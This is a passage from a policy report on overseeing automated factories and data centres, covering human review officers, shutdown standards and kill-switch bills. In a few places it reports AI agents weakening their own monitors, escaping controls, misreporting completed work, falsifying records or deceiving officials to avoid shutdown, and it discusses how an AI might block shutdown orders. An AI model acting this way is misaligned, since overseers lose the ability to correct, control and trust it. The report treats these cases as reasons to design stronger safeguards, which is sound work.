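None of these four models protects the officer from dismissal. EU data-protection law forbids companies from dismissing or penalising their data protection officers for doing their job, and a licence for automated firms could include a similar rule.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because it reassures the public and helps agencies and suppliers avoid blame for a faulty algorithm. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its oversight works, and then get public approval, before using an algorithm. A regulator could likewise require a firm to show, before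 a plant opens, that its officer catches faults.

Part of the difficulty is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably.

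The bias is weaker in some settings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while experts doing their usual work showed little or none. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of people who examine tissue samples, AI advice improved overall performance, but about 7% of the time participants abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. This was no more common under time pressure, though there may have been too few cases to detect a difference.

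These experiments mostly asked people to judge one answer at a time. An officer in an automated plant would supervise AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested a closer case, in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote faulty code that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

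Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. When they missed it, they usually rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five, so asking officers whether they are sure would not reveal much. Successful reviews took an average of 10.8 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.8. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who didn't.

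Participants' alertness also faded quickly. They caught half of the hidden faults that came immediately after a task that had visibly failed, but only one in 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but an officer in a plant that works well would see far more than one correct decision in a row.

Clearer displays might not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking an AI agent that browses the web. One participant believed the agent's report that it had put three items in a shopping cart, when it had added only two. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tried it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed something.

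People who approve requests all day also stop reading them, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls approval fatigue. Most evidence still comes from artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. A trained officer who faced a fine might do better than a laboratory volunteer. But the volunteers knew that researchers were watching them and had only six tasks to check, which may have helped them.

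### Forty decisions out of ten thousand

Suppose a plant's software makes 10,000 decisions a day and an officer spends 12 minutes on each review, a little longer than the successful reviews in the coding study. In an eight-hour day, the officer can review 40 decisions, or 0.4% of the total. The table shows what happens if the number of decisions doubles every year.

| Year | Decisions a day | Share one officer can review | Officers needed to review everything | Time for each if one officer reviews everything |
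|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 0.4% | 250 | 2.9 seconds |
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.2% | 500 | 1.4 seconds |
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.7 seconds |
| 3 | 80,000 | 0.05% | 2,000 | 0.4 seconds |

After three years, the officer sees one decision in 2,000. If the officer caught only 39% of the faults in those decisions, they would find about one in 5,000 faulty decisions. A large firm could hire 2,000 officers, but that would remove much of the saving from automation, and the firm would have to double the number again the following year.

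Most of those decisions would be trivial, such as which robot should carry which box. The officer therefore has to focus on the important ones, but each way of choosing them has its own weakness.

### Sampling

The officer could review 40 decisions chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one bad decision is:

1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ

Here p is the share of decisions that are bad, c is the officer's chance of recognising a bad one, and n is the number reviewed. If 1% of decisions are bad and the officer recognises 40% of those, the officer has about a 15% chance of catching at least one in a day's sample. Raising that chance to 95% would take 19 working days. By then a plant making 10,000 decisions a day would have made 1,900 bad ones.

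The total number of decisions doesn't appear in the formula, so 40 reviews estimate the error rate just as accurately at a plant eight times as large. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a widespread fault even when industry grows quickly, though the larger plant does eight times as much damage in the meantime. Sampling is unlikely to prevent a single disaster, because a dangerous decision that the software makes only once would have a 0.4% chance of being in the first year's sample and a 0.05% chance three years later.

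The regulator would also have to draw the sample, because a firm that chose it could leave out anything embarrassing.

### Approval for large or irreversible steps

For rare but serious decisions, the law could make the software wait for the officer. These might include building a production line, buying dangerous chemicals, switching to a new AI model or disabling a safety system. If one decision in 500 qualified, the officer would have 20 a day and could spend 24 minutes on each. If that number doubled every year, after three years the officer would have 160 a day and three minutes for each. The firm would then need more officers or a shorter list of decisions that require waiting.

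Software could avoid the list by taking many small steps. If the officer had to approve any expansion of more than 5%, a plant could expand by 4% at a time and double in size after 18 steps without approval. The law should therefore count all growth since the last approval. Small steps can also matter unexpectedly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found it hard to show people influential choices that did not seem important enough to justify an interruption.

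Even so, this is probably the most useful remedy for irreversible harm. The officer spends time on the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, and if the officer is slow, nothing goes ahead in the meantime.

### AI assistants for the officer

A second AI could read every decision and send the suspicious ones to the officer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 daily decisions are bad, and the second AI flags 90 of them along with 1% of the good ones. The officer receives 189 warnings a day, has time to check 40 and finds about 19 bad decisions, assuming for simplicity that the officer recognises every one. Checking 40 decisions at random would find one bad decision every two or three days, so the improvement is large enough to make the second AI worth having.

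After three doublings, the officer would receive about 1,500 warnings a day and still find about 19 bad decisions, but there would now be 800 to find. The assistant would have to raise far fewer false alarms for the officer to keep up, and making it less sensitive could also make it miss more faults.

An assistant that stays silent when its confidence is low can help with automation bias. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this approach reduced the harm from bad advice given to clinicians but led them to miss more real problems. In a factory, the officer might take the assistant's silence to mean that all is well.

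The assistant should come from a different supplier, because two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same faults. The officer also needs a way to check the plant without relying on either model, such as physical inspections, meter readings or random samples. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that a human reviewer is a meaningful safeguard only if they can see independently what the system is doing.

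### Plants no larger than one officer can supervise

A law could limit how many decisions a plant makes each day so that its officer can properly review all the serious ones. If an officer could review 40 serious decisions a day, and one decision in 500 were serious, the plant could make up to 20,000 decisions a day. A firm that wanted to grow beyond that would need a second officer.

Requiring human officers would limit industrial growth to what the supply of officers could support. If the number of qualified officers grew by 20% a year, automated industry could double only every 3.8 years, however fast it could build robots. If training took two years and industry doubled every year, firms would need three trainees for every officer already at work.

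The limit on each plant's size could depend on how many planted errors its officer catches. An inspector would insert known faults among the decisions, and if the officer caught fewer than, say, 80%, the plant would have to slow down or hire help. Planted faults might also keep officers alert, since participants in the coding study did better just after a visible failure. They caught 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. But every participant got feedback, so practice could explain the improvement.

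Firms would try to get around the limit by combining many decisions into one large plan for approval. A ceiling on robots or motor power per officer would be cruder, but inspectors could check it more easily.

### Why competition produces signatories

An officer who works carefully slows the firm down. Suppose two firms start at the same size and one doubles every 12 months. If careful reviews lengthen the other's doubling time to 13.2 months, it will be 27% smaller than its rival after five years. The slower firm's owners could remove that disadvantage by hiring an officer who approves everything.

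Refusals cost even more. At Binder's wage of $30 an hour, 1,000 robots do $720,000 worth of work in a day, so an officer who stops the plant for one day may cost the firm more than several years of the officer's own salary. Everyone will know what an unnecessary stop cost, but nobody may ever find out that a stop prevented an accident. The officer can end up merely signing approvals without anyone giving an improper order. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) makes a similar argument about government agencies, where AI is supposed to save the time that a careful review would take.

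Personal liability can counter pressure from an employer. The *Mills Review* suggests that it could restrain firms in a technological arms race, because a company can treat a fine as a cost of growth but an individual manager can't. A lawyer quoted by Global Relay says that directors lose interest when they hear about company fines but take notice when they hear about their own. The enforcement record in Britain and the United States weakens this threat, because an officer who will almost certainly escape punishment but could be dismissed next week will probably do what the employer wants.

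Larger penalties alone would not fix this, and they might drive careful people away and leave the job to those who were desperate or didn't understand the risk. A better rule would also hold directors and owners liable if they gave the officer too little time, ignored a warning or punished a refusal. The firm could pay the officer's salary into a fund that the regulator managed, so that no single employer controlled it. These measures would make it safer for officers to refuse, and the ban on reimbursing fines would deter them from signing without reading.

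Insurance could make careful supervision profitable. Suppose a plant's software proposes ten harmful actions a year, each of which would cause $5 million of insured damage. An officer who catches 40% of them leaves an expected loss of $30 million, while a team that catches 80% leaves $10 million. An insurer that knew the results of the planted-error tests could charge a firm with the better team up to $20 million less, which would pay for many officers. This depends on the law requiring firms to carry insurance and to pay for the harm they cause. The regulator would also have to run the tests itself, because insurers compete for customers and firms could otherwise choose the one that checked them least.

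## Shutdown requirements for automated plants and data centres

A shutdown requirement is a legal duty to ensure that a specified person or authority can stop a plant or data centre. The authority to stop a plant is useful only if the plant can stop safely. Engineers have decades of experience stopping single machines and chemical works, but much less with AI models and almost none with networks of automated firms.

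### Emergency stops on machines

The red emergency stop button on a factory machine follows an international standard, ISO 13850. The earlier edition, ISO (1996), requires the button to override all the machine's other operations, and no command can restart the machine until someone resets the button. The later edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), covers all machines except hand-held and hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function* explains that resetting the button must not restart the machine, so someone has to decide separately that it is safe to start.

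A second standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways of stopping a machine, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately. Category 1 uses the motors to stop the machine and then cuts the power, while category 2 stops it and leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, according to JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*.

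A robot arm swinging a heavy part may stop more safely if its motors brake first than if their power is cut immediately. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, lists category 1 as the default stop, with the motors braking for about a second before they lose power.

ISO's standard allows the emergency stop button only as a backup for guards and other protection. Automated plants have another reason not to rely on it, because a plant with 1,000 robots and five employees may have nobody close enough to press it.

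### Safety systems that production software can't change

A third standard, IEC 61511, covers automatic safety systems in refineries and chemical works. When a reactor starts to overheat, the ordinary control system should cool it. If the temperature still passes a set limit, a safety system with its own sensors, computer and valves cuts off the supply of chemicals. The standard calls for enough separation between the two systems that a fault in the control system can't disable the safety system.

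An automated plant could let AI run production but not alter the safety system. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the systems meant to monitor them. Wiring the safety system separately would therefore be safer than protecting it with a password.

Safety equipment can fail without anyone noticing until the day it is needed, so it needs regular tests. For a single device, engineers use this approximation:

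average chance of failing when needed ≈ λT / 2

Here λ is the number of hidden failures a year, and T is the time between tests in years. If a shut-off valve develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average and engineers test it yearly, it has a 1% chance of failing when needed. With monthly tests the chance falls to about 0.08%. The formula covers random faults but not deliberate tampering. It also applies to only one device. A government order to stop a plant would pass through telephones, staff, software and switches, any of which could fail, so tests would have to cover all of them together.

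### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, adds rules for machines that act on their own. Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts, must, where relevant, let a supervisor remotely receive information from them, stop or start them, and send them to a safe position. They must not be able to operate while this supervisory function is off. Machines whose software keeps changing its own behaviour must stay within a defined task and space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. When machines work together, their stop controls must also halt connected equipment that would be dangerous to leave running.

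The Regulation makes each machine safer to use and gives its supervisor better tools than an emergency stop button. But it does not limit how many machines one person may supervise, give any official a way to shut down a whole factory, or slow the growth in the number of machines.

### Four things a government might want to stop

| Target | How to stop it | What might carry on |
|---|---|---|
| A machine | Cut or control the power to its motors | The rest of the production line |
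| A site | Wind down production, then disconnect the grid and any generators | The firm's other sites, and AI running elsewhere |
| An AI model | Stop every copy, or cut off its users | Copies on servers that the developer doesn't control |
| A network of firms | Send orders to every site and to the suppliers that link them | Any firm that the orders miss |

A shutdown at one of these levels may leave the others running. For example, if a distant AI controls a factory's robots, stopping the AI could leave a robot holding a load with no further instructions. Each robot would need a simple local program to put the load down and stop.

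Powerful AI models are difficult to stop because they run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). OpenAI began working towards automatic shutdowns for severe problems after its agents escaped their controls and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face's systems.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps against an AI that its operators can no longer control. People could monitor the system, revoke its passwords and network access, shut down the model, shut down the data centre, force internet companies to disconnect it and, finally, cut the electricity. Each step can fail. For example, a developer can't shut down copies on someone else's servers, and cutting the electricity may not stop a data centre that has its own generators. In two recent events,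 backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials currently have no lawful way to cut an AI's electricity quickly.

The Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform, shows the danger of stopping connected sites separately. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into shared pipelines after the first explosion, which helped feed the fire. Their managers could have stopped the pumping sooner but delayed. Automated factories would also depend on one another, so a shutdown plan for one would need to include the plants that supply it.

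### Texas and California

A Texas law already lets utilities disconnect data centres, though its purpose is to protect the grid. Under Senate Bill 6, users of at least 75 MW that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut them off when the grid operator orders blackouts because of a power shortage. The law exempts certain industrial customers for whom a power cut would create danger on site. In less severe emergencies, the grid operator can tell large users with backup generators to run them or reduce demand.

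A data centre that switches to its generators helps the grid as much as one that shuts down, but its AI keeps running. The equipment Texas requires would still be useful for a shutdown, provided another law also covered the generators.

California nearly adopted a standalone shutdown requirement. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", stopping training and every copy of the model under their control. It would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million. Large computing providers would also have needed a way to stop customers' models. Developers would have had to write down when they would shut a model down and consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

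Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. This objection is strong for automated industry, because a small model that runs a chemical plant could do more physical damage than a large one that answers questions. The bill also wouldn't have covered copies of a model outside the developer's control.

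### Proposals in Washington and London

A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the government order a shutdown itself. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and members of several parties proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), which would create emergency powers over data centres.

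| Question | US bill | UK amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | A government minister |
| On what trigger? | An incident that has already occurred, such as an AI causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or resisting shutdown | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI helped compromise a computer system and that the result poses a catastrophic risk |
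| What stops? | An AI model, or some users' access to it | An AI system or a whole data centre |
| How does the order arrive? | Not specified | Through secure channels that operators must provide and rehearse using |
| Who can challenge it? | The company, first with the Secretary and then in court | The operator, in the High Court, which can award compensation |
| What must happen before restart? | Not specified | The operator must report the incident and take steps to prevent another |

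Both proposals target AI that causes an emergency, and neither would let officials stop a factory merely for growing too fast. The American bill applies only to companies that offer their AI to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A manufacturer that used its AI only in its own factories would be exempt unless the Secretary changed the definition. The British amendment has a similar gap, because it covers only AI available to many people or to essential services.

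The American bill's penalties might also be too small. A company that ignored a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. On Binder's figures, about 28,000 robots would do $20 million worth of work in a day, so for a company with a million robots, even the maximum fine would be less than 3% of the value of their work. The bill's requirement that officials check compliance, if necessary by inspecting the site, is a better safeguard.

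Britain's government rejected a kill switch for AI in September, telling the press that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*, 2026). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). That objection is reasonable for an AI that attacks computers from abroad but much weaker for a factory, since shutting down a plant in Leeds is effective whatever happens in other countries. On 19 October, the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats.

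American officials can already cut off AI that customers rent, as the ban on Claude Fable showed. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The department used export-control law, which was not written for this purpose and gives no clear standard for when to order a shutdown. Because an order can affect far more people than it names, officials who plan to stop an AI that runs factories would need to know beforehand which factories depend on it.

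### Why a sudden power cut can ruin a plant

An aluminium smelter makes metal in rows of pots filled with molten salt at about 960°C. The electric current that separates the metal also keeps the pots hot. A smelter can usually go without power for about an hour, but after several hours the contents of the pots begin to solidify. In December 2016 a fault cut power to the smelter at Portland, Australia, for more than five hours. Metal froze in many of its pots, and the plant took months to recover. In a planned closure, workers drain the pots and switch them off in sequence.

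Even shorter interruptions can disrupt chip factories, because wafers spend weeks moving through hundreds of steps that need steady temperatures and very clean air. In June 2019 a power cut of about 13 minutes hit the memory-chip factories that Toshiba Memory and Western Digital shared in Yokkaichi, Japan. Western Digital expected to lose about six billion gigabytes of memory production, and the factories took weeks to return to normal. Warning helps, but recovery can still be slow. Samsung had some notice before its factory in Austin, Texas, lost power in the winter storm of February 2021, and it still needed more than a month to recover.

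If the law only let officials cut a plant's electricity, they would have to choose between doing nothing and possibly wrecking the plant. They would hesitate to order a shutdown, and owners would fight every order.

### Stopping in stages

A staged shutdown lets officials try less disruptive measures first. Engineers would write a shutdown plan for each plant before it opened, and the regulator would approve the plan and the licence together.

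| Stage | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | New robots, new production lines and software upgrades | Existing production |
| Handover | The plant's AI | Whatever people or simpler software can operate |
| Wind-down | Production, in a planned order | Furnaces, pumps and cooling, until it is safe to stop them |
| Disconnection | Robots, servers and the generators that supply them | Sensors, ventilation and fire protection |

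The freeze matters most to a government worried about an industrial explosion, because it stops the plant from adding to its own capacity and doesn't spoil anything in the furnaces. But a frozen plant can still make machines for other factories, so the freeze would also need to restrict deliveries of robots and machine tools.

How quickly a facility must shut down depends on the danger. An industry that doubles every year grows by about 0.2% a day, so taking a day to stop it safely allows very little extra growth. An AI that is breaking into other companies' computers, however, could do serious damage in minutes. Officials might therefore disconnect a data centre's servers immediately but give a plant's furnaces several days to cool.

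Operators can shut down the AI and keep safety equipment running only if the builders wire the plant for it. The servers and robots need separate circuits from the pumps, ventilation and fire protection, with a switch on every power source that feeds them, including batteries. Otherwise, operators who need to keep a furnace safe will also have to keep the AI running.

### From the order to the restart

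Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, point out that lawmakers have left it unclear who may use a kill switch, what it turns off and when. A plan for a particular plant has to settle all three for cases such as an inspector finding 1,500 robots and a set of false reports at a factory with permission for 1,000.

The accountable officer should be able to begin any stage alone. If the officer is absent or refuses, a duty official at the regulator could impose a freeze immediately, because a mistaken freeze would do little harm. A second official would have to approve a wind-down, unless people were in immediate danger. The triggers should be facts that someone can check, such as unlicensed robots, falsified records or a failed safety test. If the trigger were "catastrophic risk", the phrase in the British amendment, officials would be arguing about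 its meaning during an emergency.

The shutdown order would go to the control room through a dedicated line, with a code proving it is genuine. A second route is important because an AI that controls the plant's network might block or alter the message. An inspector could deliver the order by hand, or the utility could signal a switch outside the AI's control. The plant would then confirm each stage of the shutdown, and officials would compare its reports with electricity meter readings. If a plant stopped 1,000 robots that had each been using 500 watts, its demand should fall by half a megawatt.

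Restarting would need a separate decision, as it does on a machine with an emergency stop. The owner shouldn't make that decision alone, because the shutdown loses them money every day, and neither should the AI that caused the problem. An outside engineer could test the repair before the regulator let production resume, and the freeze on new robots could stay in place a little longer. The US bill requires companies to preserve a stopped model's weights, which would help investigators and keep a mistaken shutdown reversible, unlike Plan A's destruction of compute.

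### Circuit breakers in stock markets

Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically. In the United States, all share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. The 15-minute pauses apply only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

The 7% rule took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

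| Date | Fall in the S&P 500 by the end of the day |
|---|---|
| 9 March | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 5.2% |

The four trading halts in March 2020 were automatic, so nobody had to decide during the panic whether the situation was bad enough to stop trading. Trading resumed on schedule each time, and the index never reached the 13% limit. It is harder to say whether the pauses calmed investors, because prices fell further after three of them and we can't know how prices would have moved without them. The episode is good evidence that an automatic halt can work as designed, but weaker evidence that it reduces the damage.

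China's experience with stock-trading halts was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. Prices hit both limits on the first day of trading under the rule. Three days later, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. Investors may have rushed to sell before trading stopped, which could have pushed prices towards the limit. Firms that expected a freeze on robots might similarly hurry to install them. Regulators could discourage this by counting orders as well as installed robots, and by leaving a wide gap between the level that triggers a freeze and the level that triggers a wind-down.

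Halting connected systems separately can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading almost 1,300 times across 471 individual shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when some of its shares weren't trading. Factories that supply one another would have a similar problem, and could also run out of parts or coolant.

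A 15-minute pause can spoil goods in production at a factory, but it does not damage the shares traded on an exchange. An automatic trigger is therefore better suited to a freeze than to a disconnection.

### False alarms

Even reliable alarms would cause many unnecessary shutdowns in a large industry. Suppose a country has 10,000 automated plants, each with 1,000 robots, and each plant has one false alarm every ten years. The country would have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or almost three a day. If each stopped a plant for a day, the lost work would be worth $720 million a year at Binder's wage, not counting any damaged equipment.

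Process engineers reduce false alarms by installing three sensors and acting only when two agree. If each sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false warning at a given moment, the chance that at least two do so together is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The system can also detect a real danger if one sensor misses it. But the calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently, and an AI could falsify the readings from all three at once. At least two of the sensors should therefore be ones that the AI can't tamper with, such as a utility's electricity meter and a camera that the regulator owns.

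### Sabotage of the switch

Anyone who wants to stop a plant, or to prevent others from stopping it, has a reason to attack its shutdown system. In 2017 attackers installed malware, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. An error in the attack shut the plant down, which led to the discovery of the malware. Safety equipment also depends on staff to keep it separate. These controllers had a physical key that could block changes to their software, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes.

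A switch that covered thousands of plants would be more dangerous, because an enemy who took control of it could stop much of a country's industry. Slashdot summarised a 2024 proposal for AI chips that would slow down or stop unless their digital licence was regularly renewed. That proposal raised the same concern, because criminals could attack the licensing system.

Designers also have to choose what a plant does if it loses the regulator's signal. A saboteur who cuts the line can prevent a shutdown if the plant is designed to keep running, or cause one if it is designed to stop. As a compromise, the staged plan freezes expansion and sends an inspector to the site but lets production continue.

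Requiring several people to approve a large shutdown would make it harder for one corrupt official to misuse the switch. If two named people must agree, and each has a 90% chance of being reachable within an hour, the order can be approved in that time in 81% of cases. If any two of three people are enough, the figure rises to about 97%.

### When people depend on the plant

McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that shutting down AI could disrupt work worldwide, and advises organisations to prepare for it. The disruption would grow with automation. Once AI and robots did most of the work, as they do in Plan A by 2035, stopping all of them would cut off food, medicine and electricity, so in practice a government could no longer do it.

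To keep the option of a shutdown, a government would have to prepare while people could still manage without the machines. The US bill directs officials to consider whether companies should be able to move essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. A licence could require this ability of any plant that makes essential goods, along with enough stock to last through a wind-down and restart. Governments could also prevent one model from running a whole sector. If four unrelated models each ran a quarter of a country's food factories, officials could stop one and keep three-quarters of the output. Companies would object to the cost of using different suppliers, since the best model would usually be the cheapest to run.

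### Reluctance to use it

Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which an AI supplies false records, so the company running it sees nothing wrong. They add that a capable AI could persuade or deceive the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. Even without deception, officials might wait for more evidence, as the managers near Piper Alpha did. A law could make it easier to act by freezing expansion automatically when certain facts appear, so that officials would have to decide to lift the freeze rather than to impose it.

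Compensation would also let officials act on weaker evidence, because they would have less fear of ruining a blameless owner. The British amendment would allow such owners to recover the cost of a mistaken shutdown. The fund should not pay firms that had hidden robots or falsified records, because they would then profit from being caught.

Regular drills would make a shutdown more familiar and reveal what else stops working when a plant shuts down. Stopping each plant for one day a year would reduce its annual output by about 0.3% and add the cost of restarting. Smelters and chip factories couldn't stop for that long without damage. A smelter could instead stop one row of pots for less than an hour, and a chip factory could practise freezing its expansion and handing control to simpler software.

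## Whether limits survive competition between firms and countries

A law that binds every firm in a country removes most of the competitive pressure at home, because a firm that obeys it loses nothing to rivals that must obey it too. Competition from abroad is harder to deal with. Binder thinks stopping automated industry entirely would be very hard, because firms could build it almost anywhere and the profits would be enormous. If one American state bans automated factories, they go to neighbouring states. If the United States bans them and China doesn't, China ends up with far more industry. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing robots and AI, and Binder concludes that at least one country would allow it.

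### How quickly a gap opens

Suppose two economies start at the same size. One caps its growth at 30% a year and the other grows by 100%.

| Years | Size at 30% growth | Size at 100% growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 32 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 1,024 | 74 |

A gap of this size would affect security as well as incomes. Binder argues that military power still depends on industry, and that a country with automated factories would need few workers or soldiers, so it could outgun a far more populous one. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading country in AI could dominate the others through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. A government that feared this might abandon a cap it otherwise thought wise.

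The danger from a country that rejects limits on industrial growth depends on the size of its economy. If a country with 1% of world output grew by 100% a year while everyone else grew by 30%, it would need almost 11 years to match the rest of the world combined. A country with 20%, roughly the share of the United States or China, would need just over three. Other governments would have time to respond to a small haven for robot factories, but much less time if a great power refused to adopt the limits.

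### Restraint as a game

Game theory can show when two rival countries would both keep to a limit. The values in this table are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps the limit | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 10 each | A gets 2, B gets 13 |
| **A expands** | A gets 13, B gets 2 | 6 each |

A and B each gain by expanding, whatever the other does. Both therefore expand and get 6, although each would get 10 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it matches the situation Binder describes.

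Now suppose other countries' trade penalties cut the reward for expanding alone from 13 to 9. A then does best by matching B, keeping the limit if B keeps it and expanding if B expands. With these numbers, A should keep the limit only if it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that B will.

In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone but will race if it expects the other to. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma because the winner could lose control of what it built. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also ranks mutual restraint above racing alone. The argument is weaker for factories, because a government that believed it could control its own robots might still prefer to expand alone. Other countries would then have to make that choice less attractive.

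Inspections can do this if cheating is likely to be found. In the first table, a country that cheats in secret gains 3 points. If its rival finds out and expands too, the cheat falls from 10 to 6, a loss of 4. Keeping the limit is the better choice when:

chance of detection > gain from cheating / (gain from cheating + loss if caught)

Here the chance of detection has to be above 3/7, or 43%. A further penalty of 5 points would lower the threshold to 25%. Without that penalty, the threshold would rise to 60% if slow inspections gave the cheat time to gain 6 points instead of 3. Delays matter a great deal at these growth rates, because an economy that secretly grew by 100% a year instead of 30% would be 4% ahead after a month and 54% ahead after a year.

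*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause on AI between two countries and links the cost of deterring cheating to the time available to respond. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement is more stable if the first country to break it gains little. It is also more stable if it greatly reduces the risk of a catastrophe, because a country that leaves gives up that protection.

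### Withholding chips and machine tools

Countries with a cap could slow the others by refusing to sell them essential equipment. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate because so few factories make them, but a robot factory needs so few that a modest smuggled supply would be enough for many factories.

Binder expects machine tools, which cut and shape the parts of other machines, to be scarce in the early years, so an embargo on them would hurt most then. However, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that China leads the United States in making computer-controlled machine tools, industrial robots, batteries and power plants. An embargo would achieve little unless China joined it.

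Companies have evaded past embargoes. During the Cold War, Western countries and Japan restricted sales of advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, after describing them in the export papers as a simpler model. The sale became public only in 1987.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes England's bans on the export of key industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People still smuggled out machines, blueprints and expertise from the 1780s to the 1840s. By then the bans seemed futile, and Parliament repealed them.

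Leaks would matter more if the smuggled machines could help make copies of themselves. A country that obtained 1% of the machine tools it wanted, and doubled its stock every year, would have all of them in less than seven years. Needing precision bearings and electronic controllers would probably slow it down, since few companies make good ones. An embargo might therefore delay the country by several years, which would be useful if governments used the time to negotiate.

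### Charges at the border

A country with a cap could also tax imports from countries without one. If a permit adds $23 to the cost of each robot hour, a product that takes two robot hours costs $46 more to make. A $46 tax on the same product from abroad would remove the advantage of making it without permits.

Climate policy offers some evidence on how much industry moves without such charges. The European Union has put a price on industrial carbon emissions since 2005, and Naegele and Zaklan found in 2019 that this had not measurably shifted manufacturing emissions abroad. This is only mildly reassuring, because prices were low for much of that period and factories got most of their permits free. In economic models of stricter policies, more emissions move abroad. Across 25 modelling studies that Branger and Quirion pooled in 2014, an average of about 14% of the emissions a policy cut at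 home reappeared elsewhere, or 6% with a border charge.

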